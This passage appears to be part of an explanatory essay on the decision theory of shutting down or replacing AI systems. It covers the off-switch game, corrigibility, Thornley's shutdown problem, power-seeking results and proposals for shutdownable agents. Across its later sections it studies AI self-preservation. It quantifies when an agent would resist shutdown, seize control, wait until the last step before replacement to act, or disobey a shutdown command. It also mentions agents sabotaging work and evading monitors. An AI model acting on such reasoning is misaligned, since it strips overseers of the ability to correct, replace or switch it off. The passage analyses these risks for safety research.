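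In a second model, Jones considers a one-off gamble on AI that would bring unlimited consumption at once. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and a rate of time preference of 1% a year (net of births), society should accept a risk of up to 7.1%. Lowering that rate to −0.45% reduces the acceptable risk to 3.1%. But if the AI would also halve the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because a more patient society values longer lives more.

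Jones adds that it may be best to delay using the AI while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), tests this, and in its corrected code a pause is sometimes the best choice.

### Waiting before paying for installation

A firm may also be better off going without a system if installing today's version would tie the firm to old technology. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying an AI system now with running a limited pilot or waiting. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, but the argument is purely mathematical.

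The model has two dates. A firm that deploys at the first date pays the installation cost and earns today's surplus, but captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A firm that waits earns nothing at first, then sees the new technology and decides whether to pay for it. Suppose that today's system yields 1 per period and costs 0.5 to install. The next one will yield either 1 or 4, with equal probability, and a firm that has already deployed captures only 20% of the improvement. The average improvement is 1.5, so the two options are worth

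- Deploy: 1 − 0.5 + γ(1 + 0.2 × 1.5) = 0.5 + 1.3γ
- Wait: γ(½ × 0.5 + ½ × 3.5) = 2γ

Waiting is better if γ exceeds about 0.71. This corresponds to a discount rate below 40% a year if the two dates are one year apart, or below about 7% a year if they are five years apart.

A pilot can be better still if the firm can use what it learns with the next system. If what it learns would make the firm 20% more productive with whatever it installs later, the pilot is worth 2.5γ minus its cost, so it beats waiting if it costs less than 0.5γ.

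The case for waiting depends on lock-in, which means that a firm that deploys early cannot pay for installation again. If it could pay another 0.5 to replace its system when the better one appears, deploying early would be worth 0.5 + 2.25γ, which is more than 2γ at every discount factor. The model also assumes the firm has not yet installed anything. A firm with a system already running has paid for installation, so keeping the system is worth 1 + 1.3γ, which is more than 2γ for any γ up to 1. With these numbers, the model supports delaying a purchase, but it would support switching off a running system only if lock-in were stronger or the successor were much better.

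### The reply: a certain loss for an uncertain gain

The obvious objection is that switching off the incumbent loses v from the first day and may not speed up the successor. Suppose the successor will arrive in six years if the incumbent keeps running. Switching off has some chance of bringing it forward by a year, and otherwise doesn't affect the arrival date. With v = 1 and V = 10, an owner who doesn't discount should switch off only if the chance of earlier arrival is above 60%. At a discount rate of 5%, that chance must be above 68%.

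There are good reasons to doubt the chance is usually so high. The successor may depend on an idea that more chips won't produce. Customers may also account for less of a developer's compute than outsiders suppose. Gan puts paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute spending at 38% at most. But Gan also reports that Anthropic treats its compute as one pool that it can move between uses, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so a developer in that position could at least use the freed chips.

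The incumbent may even bring the successor closer. Its revenue can pay for research, and it can do some of the research itself. As Gan points out, much AI research is software engineering, so a model that automates software engineering speeds up work on its successors. In that case d is negative, and the delay argument becomes a reason to keep the incumbent. A developer could, however, stop offering it to customers but keep using it for research.

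Using the present system can also teach people how to make the next one safer. In Gan's scenario, half of ordinary safety learning needs no compute of its own and may come from studying models already in use. In Gan's summary of the economic research, Acemoglu and Lensman favour gradual adoption when society learns about a technology's risks over time, while Gans finds that learning from adoption itself generally favours faster adoption. An owner who expects to learn mainly from use has less reason to switch the system off early.

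Even where the incumbent competes with safety work for compute, the owner can scale the incumbent back instead of switching it off. In Gan's scenario, a developer that gives up 11.5% of its customer services during the 18 months, and uses the freed compute for safety research early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers give up their least valuable uses first, so each further cut in service takes away uses they value more.

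The danger argument is harder to answer because it doesn't require the successor to arrive any sooner. It can also hold when the owner thinks the incumbent is probably harmless. For example, if an owner with a 1% discount rate sees a 20% chance that the incumbent carries a hazard of 1% a year and an 80% chance that it is harmless, the average hazard is about 0.2% a year, twice the threshold in the table.

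But switching off the incumbent can also be dangerous, because it may be protecting the firm against cyberattacks, or its customers may move to a rival's less careful system. So h should be the hazard that running the incumbent adds minus the hazard it prevents. If it adds 0.2% a year and prevents 0.3%, the owner should keep it running at any discount rate, and a more patient owner has a stronger reason to do so.

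## The case for an assistant that leaves the decision to the human it serves

An owner who weighs v against V has to know what both systems are worth. An AI assistant may know a lot about its own work but still be unsure what its owner wants. One proposal is therefore that the assistant should leave the decision to the owner, by announcing what it would do and accepting a shutdown if the owner prefers that. The main argument for this is that an assistant whose only aim is to help has its own reason to defer.

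### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* has two players, a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to maximize the person's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for that person. It has one action in mind, but it does not know the action's utility, U, which may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the off switch. The result is U.
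- Shut itself down. The result is 0.
- Defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then either lets it go ahead, for a result of U, or switches the robot off, for a result of 0.

The person knows U and chooses rationally, so they allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative. Deferring therefore gives the larger of U and 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Acting at once is worth E[U], and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is at least as good as the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

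For example, suppose the action is equally likely to be worth −40 or +60. Acting is worth 10 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. Deferring is worth 30 on average, because the person blocks the action when it would do harm.

Deferring helps only because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off with the same probability instead, deferring would be worth half of 10, and the robot would do better to act. The robot must also be unsure about U, but designers can't simply add doubt to make it defer, because *The Off-Switch Game* shows that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

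### Adding a successor

Shutting down is given a value of zero for convenience, and later versions of the game use other values. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, assume that switching the robot off leaves the person with the status quo, such as the best risotto recipe they already know. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the value of switching off vary with the state of the world. Neither paper considers a more capable system due to replace the robot, so the successor arithmetic below extends the game and is not a published result.

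Let S be the present value of the extra benefit the person gets from the successor by switching the incumbent off now. S is 0 under the baseline's assumptions and positive if the incumbent would delay or endanger the successor.

The person now allows the action only if U is greater than S, so deferring is worth E[max(U, S)]. If S is 30, acting is still worth 10, shutting down is worth 30, and deferring is worth 45, the average of 60 and 30.

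| S | Act | Shut down | Defer | Gain from deferring over the next best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| 60 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The robot gains most from asking when S is 10, because acting and shutting down then look equally good. Above 10, the gain shrinks as the successor improves. Once S exceeds 60, even the good outcome of acting is worth less than the successor, so the person's answer can't change the decision and the robot might as well shut itself down.

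The discount rate affects the decision through S. Suppose the action's effects are immediate, while switching off brings a benefit of 90 in five years. S is then 85.6 at a discount rate of 1%, 70.5 at 5% and 44.7 at 15%. A person who discounts at less than about 8.4% a year would switch the robot off whatever its action is worth. A less patient person would want to hear about the action before deciding.

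A successor also changes what the robot can learn from a shutdown. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game, in which an assistant called Rob wonders whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. With no successor, Alice switches Rob off 40% of the time, and only when she would have disliked the hotel. If S is 30, she switches him off 70% of the time, and in three out of seven of those cases she would have liked the hotel but the successor was better.

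An assistant that treated every shutdown as evidence of harm would therefore draw the wrong conclusion. A successor trained on records of those shutdowns would make the same mistake unless the records included Alice's reasons.

### When the person is wrong or knows less

A robot's reason to defer to a person depends on how good the person's judgment is compared with its own. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

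If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever U is, the value of deferring in the example with −40 and +60 falls by 50ε. The robot should still ask if ε is below 40% when S is 0, below 30% when S is 30 and below 10% when S is 50. A given error rate loses the same value in each case, but asking gains less when the successor is better. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, which they will be if the successor is only slightly better than the action.

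Confidence can also stop a robot from asking. In another of Neth's examples, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if her answers are reliable, so Rob should book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. Alice might mislead Rob because of a bad connection, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. With a successor worth 30, the value of deferring to a reliable Alice rises to 48, and Rob should ask as long as the chance of a misleading answer is below 31%. A successor therefore gives a robot that is confident in its own plan a much stronger reason to ask.

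The robot could listen to the person and then decide for itself. Neth points out that this is never worse for the robot than acting without listening, but it isn't deference. If the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, Rob would hear Alice refuse and book the hotel anyway. Neth also doubts that real systems would always value information as the theorem requires. The proof assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability, but revising them this way can take an infeasible amount of computation. Neth accepts that such robots might defer most of the time, but objects to calling this a guarantee because one failure could do permanent damage.

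Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking the person carries even a small penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred, but robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

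The person may also lack information that the assistant has. In an example by Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the person knows which version the computer runs. Running code that matches the version gains 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old version, for a loss of 5, while old code on the new version loses 1. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best possible average is 1. If it asks only when it has new code and runs old code without asking, the average is 1.75, because the person can infer from being asked that the code is new.

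Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. Both players are better off on average, but the person has lost some control.

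The same thing can happen with a successor. Suppose that only the robot knows whether its action is worth −40 or +60, and only the person knows whether S is 0 or 80, with even odds in each case. If the robot always asks, the person learns nothing about the action, so they allow it when S is 0 and switch the robot off when S is 80, for an average of 45. If the robot asks only about good actions and shuts itself down otherwise, the average is 55. Always asking and telling the person what it knows also averages 55. This fits a general result by Garber and colleagues that if the robot can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. An incumbent that helps to build its successor may know things about it that the owner does not, so the owner has a good reason to demand full reports.

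### When the robot could try something else

In the original game, the robot has only one action and one chance to take it, so it gives up no later opportunities by shutting down. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with relaxing the single-round assumption. In Freedman and Gleave's example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, worth −1 and 1 a round, but it does not know these values. It proposes the action worth −1 first, and the person tells it to shut down.

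The robot can infer from the shutdown command that the action it proposed was bad, but it learns nothing about the other action. With 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the command, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose the other action in the next one. This failure is fairly mild because the robot never takes the action that the person rejected, but it has disobeyed a shutdown command to help.

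Discounting alone doesn't solve the problem. If the second action has a 50% chance of being good, staying on is worth 49.5 with no discounting and 9.4 with a discount factor of 0.95 per round. Even with a factor of 0.5, it is worth 0.5, still more than the zero from shutting down.

A successor that can take the second action may change the answer. Suppose the successor would do the job twice as well as the robot, but would start ten rounds later than the robot could, and only if the robot shuts down now.

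| Discount factor per round | Robot stays on | Robot shuts down for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 89.0 |
| 0.95 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

The robot should obey if its discount factor is above about 0.933 and stay on if it is lower. A more patient robot has more reason to obey because the reward for obeying comes later. If the successor were no better than the robot, the robot should stay on at any discount factor, since shutting down would only lose the ten rounds. The calculation assumes that the robot values the successor's help to the person as much as its own, which an agent with its own goals might not.

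A simpler remedy is to give the person a third reply, "not that, but stay on". A rational person would then tell the robot to shut down only if none of its actions were better than the alternative. But this requires the person to judge everything the robot might do in later rounds, which is much harder than judging one proposal. A robot that knew this would have more reason to doubt a shutdown command. If it asked about every small step instead, the questions would be easier, but there could be so many that the robot would hardly be worth having.

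### When the robot's idea of the goal is wrong

The argument for deference also assumes that the robot is trying to maximize the person's utility and is only unsure what that is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such an agent as a difficult open problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if a programmer makes a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot infers a person's goals from what they do.)

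In Carey's example, one action is worth 1 for certain. The other is worth 2 or −50 at even odds, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot believe the second action is worth 2 or 54, so that it takes this action whatever the person says. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and the action is harmful, for a loss of 50. The average result is therefore about −1, and the person would be better off without the robot.

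Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects a value of at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores a command to shut down. It is choosing between two possible values that are both wrong, so no answer from the person can lead it to the right one.

If the designers force the robot to obey, the average result rises to 0.9. The person asks for the safe action and shuts down any robot that starts the other one. But a faulty robot will, if it can, avoid situations in which the person can give the command. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, working robots shut down too and nobody gains anything. If the reward exactly replaces what the robot expects to lose, the robot obeys when avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off and disobeys when avoiding it would leave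 it slightly better off.

Carey adds that a wrong discount rate can cause related problems. For instance, a robot that discounts more steeply than the person will undervalue a successor that is years away. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

### "We can serve your goal better without you"

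The best-known objection to relying on uncertainty concerns what happens once the agent has learned all it can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this objection the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

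The case for deference is in effect an argument about a successor. People tell the agent that it should let them switch it off because they know more about its true goal than it does and can serve that goal better without it, either by acting themselves or by building a better system.

Suppose the agent's true goal is one of ten equally likely candidates, and pursuing the wrong one achieves nothing. Acting on a guess then achieves, on average, 10% of what is possible. If people would achieve 40% by themselves, the agent should let them switch it off. The same holds whenever people would serve the agent's goal better than its guess would, even if they wouldn't serve it very well.

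MIRI objects that the agent could instead refuse to shut down, study the people until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursue that goal itself. This could achieve 100%. *The Off-Switch Game* concedes that a robot with other ways to learn about the person's wishes might disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

The discount factor matters here because learning takes time. If it takes ten years, and people could start achieving their 40% at once, the agent should stay on only if γ^10 is greater than 0.4, so γ must be above about 0.912. Patience therefore favours disobedience in this example, whereas it favoured obedience in the 100-round game, because the larger, later reward now comes from staying on. If people had to wait 15 years for a successor before achieving anything, the agent would prefer to stay on at any discount factor.

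An agent that had learned the person's true goal would do little harm by staying on. If a successor could serve that goal better, the agent would hand over without being asked, as the robot in the off-switch game does when S exceeds 60. The danger is that an agent might instead settle on a goal that is close to the true one in some respects and disastrous in others. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has a reason to ask them which colour they like, but no further use for their opinion once they have answered.

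Russell replies that an agent could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones from the start. If the agent begins with a broad range of possibilities, evidence should move it towards the truth, and until then it has reason to be cautious and ask permission. Even if the designers had excluded the exact truth, a goal that captured 99.9% of what people want would probably leave them much better off than their own efforts.

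Russell also argues that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the agent should ask first unless the action is certain to be harmless. This reply is stronger when a successor is due, because an incumbent that stays on to learn may be using computing capacity that the successor needs. The agent would then have to ask whether the person minds the delay. However, an agent with the wrong goal would also misjudge how much the delay matters, since it would use that goal to judge the successor's value.

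Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops learning when it expects no further evidence worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. The agent can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would lead the agent to a goal far from human values. Nobody would need to switch off an agent with a perfect rule, but an agent whose rule contained a mistake would not let anyone correct it.

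The two therefore disagree mainly about whether the agent could end up with a wrong idea of the goal that no evidence would correct. Carey's sign error shows that this is possible in principle, but not how likely it is. An owner who expects a successor has a particular reason to worry, because they may be planning to fix the current agent's faults by replacing it.

Some later proposals don't rely on the agent's doubts about its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of separate utilities is enough to guarantee that the agent accepts correction in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lets the person explicitly tell the robot to shut down, so the robot doesn't have to infer that wish from their opinion of one action. An owner expecting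 a successor needs such an instruction because they may want to switch off a current agent that has done nothing wrong.

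## The case that a patient agent with its own goals will resist being succeeded

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it wants whatever the person wants. But an incumbent with a goal of its own, such as discovering facts or making paperclips, can't work towards that goal once it is off, so it may try to keep running when its owner plans to replace it. How much it will give up to keep running depends partly on how much it cares about the future.

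### What a patient agent will pay

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that a patient agent will sometimes achieve less of its goal now in order to influence whether it shuts down later. This is the third theorem in the paper, and it applies to any agent that meets four conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It is indifferent between two histories if, in both, it achieves the same amount at every step and shuts down at the same step.
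- Its preferences are complete. For any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to either would decide the matter.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

The agent must also have some patience, which here means that it accepts some trades in which it achieves less at one step and more at a later one. If it prefers carrying on to shutting down, it will also prefer carrying on after such a trade, so it would make an early sacrifice to prevent the shutdown. If it prefers shutting down, then by similar reasoning it would make a sacrifice to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent, it would make a sacrifice to prevent the shutdown or to cause it.

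Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Suppose that, having found 50 today, it doesn't care whether it shuts down tonight or spends tomorrow finding nothing and then shuts down. It must then prefer finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down tonight. It would therefore give up the 50 facts it could find today to stay switched on tomorrow.

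A more patient agent would give up more to stay on. With a constant discount factor of γ per day, it would give up as many as 101γ facts for one extra day that brings 101 facts, which is about 50 if γ is 0.5 and 100 if γ is 0.99. If staying on would bring 101 facts every day forever, it would give up as many as 101γ/(1 − γ), which is 101 facts if γ is 0.5, 1,919 if it is 0.95 and 9,999 if it is 0.99.

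An agent that was indifferent about when it shut down would be safer, but an agent with complete preferences will rarely be indifferent. Suppose an agent could find from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and Thornley shows that the agent can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of these pairs.

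### Why most goals might favour staying on

Thornley's theorem leaves open whether an agent will want to prevent its shutdown or cause it. A result by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) suggests that preventing it is more common. A running agent can still reach many different states, while one that is shut down stays off. Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among those states, and find that keeping more options open is best for at least as many of the shuffles as giving them up. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines this result in detail.

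For example, suppose an agent must choose one of ten states and stay in it forever, and in one of those states it is switched off. If its favorite state is picked at random, there is a one in ten chance that it will choose to be off.

The theorem holds at every discount rate. In the ten-state example, the agent collects the same reward at every step, so it makes the same choice whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99. So an agent can want to stay on without being especially patient, and patience mainly affects how much it will sacrifice to do so. Turner and colleagues also conjecture something stronger, that the best plans for very patient agents (γ close to 1) involve accumulating resources at the expense of others.

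Patience matters more in a later theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes. They start with rewards that make shutting down the best choice, then swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If γ is high enough, the agent now does better by staying on. It needs to be patient because returning to that state takes time.

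### Putting a price on resistance

The model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* gives the agent a reward of r per step and a chance p, at each step, that humans shut it down for good. The agent can instead seize control, after which nobody can switch it off. This costs it a one-off amount C and the reward for that step. The two options are worth

- Stay under human control: r/(1 − γ(1 − p))
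- Seize control: γr/(1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, staying under control is worth 50.25r and seizing control is worth 99r − C. The agent therefore gains by resisting if C is below 48.75r, or 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, this threshold falls to about 3.7r. If C is zero and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, the agent resists when γ is above about 0.91.

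These figures assume that the attempt always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the agent with γ = 0.99 would need a success rate of at least 51% even if the attempt had no other downside.

According to the paper, an owner who realizes that the agent would lose nothing by fighting should shut it down first, so the two can't coexist peacefully for long. The owner's suspicion gives the agent more reason to escape. If it raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 10% a step, staying under control is worth only 9.2r to an agent with γ = 0.99, which would then give up as much as 89.8r to escape.

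### Adding a successor

In the paper's model, the agent gets nothing after a shutdown. The model leaves out the successor, which may continue some of the agent's work. The calculation below includes a successor and is not a published result.

Let r be 1, and suppose that after a shutdown the successor produces s per step, judged by the agent's own goal. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 100. An agent that doesn't resist expects to produce 50.25 of that itself, which leaves 49.75 to be multiplied by s. It should resist only if

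99 − C > 50.25 + 49.75s.

If resisting carries no extra penalty, the agent has no incentive to resist once s reaches about 0.98. This threshold is below 1 because the agent loses one step's reward when it seizes control. If C is 20, the incentive disappears once s reaches about 0.58.

| Discount factor | Agent's own expected output if it doesn't resist | s at which it stops resisting, C = 0 | s at which it stops resisting, C = 20 |
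|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 0.69 | Never resists |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

A more patient agent demands more of its successor. But no agent in the table, however patient, would resist a successor that served its goal as well as the agent does. Whether an agent resists therefore depends as much on shared goals as on patience.

The agent doesn't need to be certain that the successor will share its goal. If the successor is ten times as productive as the agent and has a 10% chance of sharing the goal, s is 1 on average, provided that a successor without the goal would neither advance it nor set it back. If a successor without the goal would undo the agent's work at a rate of 1 per step, s falls to 0.1 on average. If the agent wants to discover the facts itself, rather than just have someone discover them, s is 0 however good the successor is.

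When s is well above 1, the agent has the opposite incentive. If s is 2 and γ is 0.99, immediate replacement is worth 198 to the agent, while waiting for the owner to act is worth 149.75. The agent would give up as much as 48.25 in value to bring its own shutdown forward, almost as much as it would give up to prevent a shutdown if the successor were worthless. An owner who still needed the incumbent, or who disagreed with it about the successor, might not want this.

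### When the agent knows its time is short

If shutdown could come at any step, the agent does best to resist immediately or never, but a fixed replacement date changes this. Suppose the earlier agent with γ = 0.99 places no value on its successor, the attempt to resist doesn't itself reduce the agent's reward, and failure means immediate shutdown. With 100 steps left, trying is better than never resisting only if the chance of success is above 64%. With ten steps left, it must be above 9.7%, and with one step left, above 1%.

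Each step of waiting also brings a guaranteed reward. If the agent's chance of resisting successfully won't change, it should therefore wait until the last step before the switch-off date, so good behaviour long before then is weak evidence of what it will do at the end. In practice, its chance would probably fall as the date approached, because the developer could use newer and more capable systems to monitor it. The agent might then have to act early or look for another way to protect its goal.

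The agent could help a later system that shares its goal, but there may not be one. Developers change their training data and methods between models, and could do so deliberately to make successive models less likely to share unwanted goals. An agent too weak to take control may therefore share an interest with its owner, since neither wants a later system with different goals to take over.

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that developers offer such agents deals. The agent might admit that its goals aren't the ones its developer intended, reveal past sabotage, or help make later systems safer. In return, the developer would put money into a fund for the agent's goals. Most of the money might stay in the fund for years, until people could check whether the agent had kept its side of the deal.

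That delay suits a patient agent better than an impatient one. Suppose the developer promises 100 units in ten years, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that the developer will keep its word. The promise is worth 45 units today to an agent that discounts at 1% a year, but only 12 to one that discounts at 15%.

Deals with the agent face other obstacles. The agent must be capable enough to have something to offer but not so capable that it would rather fight, and if progress is fast, it may be in that position for only a few months. A company can't make binding promises on behalf of governments or future generations. Bargaining may also reveal goals that the developer could then train away. The developer can't quickly verify that the agent is keeping a promise not to sabotage anything. The most practical deals may be small ones that both sides can complete soon, such as immediate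 payment for checkable evidence of misaligned goals.

### Would real agents behave like this?

Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily seek something just because it would be useful. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent that cares about human wishes as well as facts may accept replacement even if it expects fewer facts as a result. Resisting shutdown is also a much smaller step than disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues connect the two only through their conjecture about resources.

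Thorstad also doubts that counting goals can predict behaviour. Suppose that designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most shuffles of the agent's rewards favour going there. Designers could then easily retire their agents. But if a sophisticated agent would realize that counting sheep for ever is much like being off, and so avoid Dreamland, the number of states available is a poor guide to what it will choose.

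In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad makes a related objection to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that fit its training. But someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Likewise, an agent that has learned to obey requests may also obey a new kind of shutdown request. This seems a strong objection to treating an agent's goals as randomly chosen, though it depends on the training having taught the right lesson.

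The same paper points out that a request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked. An agent may infer from a shutdown request that carrying on is dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes also has a reason to comply because they asked. This argument targets Thornley's first theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, an assumption the third theorem doesn't need.

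In the model of seizing control, respect for human wishes works like a large C, because the agent counts disobedience as a loss. A more patient agent needs more of this respect to be deterred. With a worthless successor and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, a C of 49 is enough at a discount factor of 0.99, but at 0.999 it must be about 908. Thornley similarly worries that training agents not to tamper with their shutdown buttons might produce an aversion too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain, or too narrow to cover tricks that weren't covered in training, such as building a decoy button.

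Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt that nearly every advanced agent will resist replacement. They are weaker against the narrower claim that an agent will resist if it is patient, expects little from its successor and puts little weight on obedience. How common such agents will be depends on training and can't be derived from the theorems.

### Making the agent impatient

Designers could train an agent with rewards that shrink quickly over time. Thornley considers this promising but warns that it makes the agent less useful. In the model of seizing control, an agent facing a 1% chance of shutdown will pass up a free chance to escape only if its discount factor is about 0.91 or less. It would then value a reward 50 steps away at less than 1% of an immediate one, which would seriously handicap it on any long task.

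The agent can be more patient if it loses more by resisting. If C is 20, the discount factor can be as high as 0.983, at which a reward 50 steps away keeps about 42% of its value. The owner then has to make sure that the agent would lose that much by any method of resisting, including methods that nobody has thought of.

An impatient agent may also build patient ones. It has no particular reason to pass on its impatience, and it has a reason not to if a patient helper would finish today's task sooner. This is especially worrying when the incumbent helps to build its own successor, because the owner might end up with an agent that resists being replaced, when the old one never did.

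### Making it indifferent to how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving agents incomplete preferences instead. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the agent's life up to its shutdown. The agent prefers some lives to others of the same length but has no preference between lives of different lengths, however much it achieves in them. Designers train this by lowering the agent's reward when it keeps choosing the same length of life, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random.

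Outside training, an agent can rarely be sure how long it will run, whatever it does. Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind will then compare its options separately for each possible run length and ignore how likely each length is.

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of staying on to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of staying on to make two. An agent that maximized its expected number of paperclips would resist, because that gives 1.8 on average instead of 1.2. The POST agent compares the two choices separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip instead of none if it shuts down after the first step, and three instead of two if it shuts down after the second, so it doesn't resist.

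Unlike an impatient agent, this agent can still make long-term investments. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. The version Thornley recommends adds up what each option earns if the agent stops before the next step and if it keeps running. Taking the $1 now earns $1 in both cases, for a total of $2. Waiting earns nothing in the first case and $3 in the second, for a total of $3, so the agent waits.

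A drawback is that the agent will be reckless about being shut down. In another example, it can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft, and will earn a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of shutdown is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works honestly. The agent steals because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not it is shut down, even though honest work would earn about $100 on average and theft only $3. Thornley replies that the owner can switch the agent off and retrain it not to steal, because it doesn't resist.

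*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the loss of performance can be very large. It discusses work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents of this kind to collect coins in simple grid worlds where pressing a button gave them more time. The agents pressed it only some of the time. They would do the same however many extra coins the button made available, so there is no limit to how many they could miss.

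Thornley also thinks such an agent is unlikely to build others that resist shutdown, because the easiest way for it to build a helper is to copy itself, and the copies would be just as indifferent to when they shut down. But an agent that is indifferent to when it shuts down can still care about what happens afterwards. If its goal is for the world to contain more paperclips, it may have a reason to give its successor the same goal.

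### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the main goal of shutting itself down, and a second goal of being helpful if it can't. The designers put the shutdown button behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable AI could get past. For example, visiting a certain web page might unlock the button, so an AI that gained unrestricted internet access would switch itself off. Conitzer credits Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson with a closely related proposal, which includes offering to shut an AI down if it completes tasks.

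Patience is dangerous in an agent that aims to shut itself down. Before doing so, a patient agent might launch other AIs to make sure it stays off, or change its surroundings so that its plan can't fail. Conitzer therefore wants the agent's goal to include shutting down quickly and with little effect on the world.

This agent wouldn't resist being replaced, but it might leave before the successor was ready. Conitzer imagines people coming to depend on an AI that one day finds a way to shut itself down. The owner would then lose v each year until the successor arrived, and might be tempted to restart the old system behind a stronger barrier, which would defeat the purpose of the first barrier. Promising to shut the agent down when the successor is ready would give it a reason to help, but also to exaggerate how ready the successor is.

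### Rewarding it for making way

*Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) proposes rewarding an agent for being easy to replace, which includes reasoning openly, helping with its own shutdown and supporting the development of successors. Mao claims that shutdown then becomes the agent's best option whenever a better successor exists. The paper doesn't prove this, and whether it holds depends heavily on the size of the reward.

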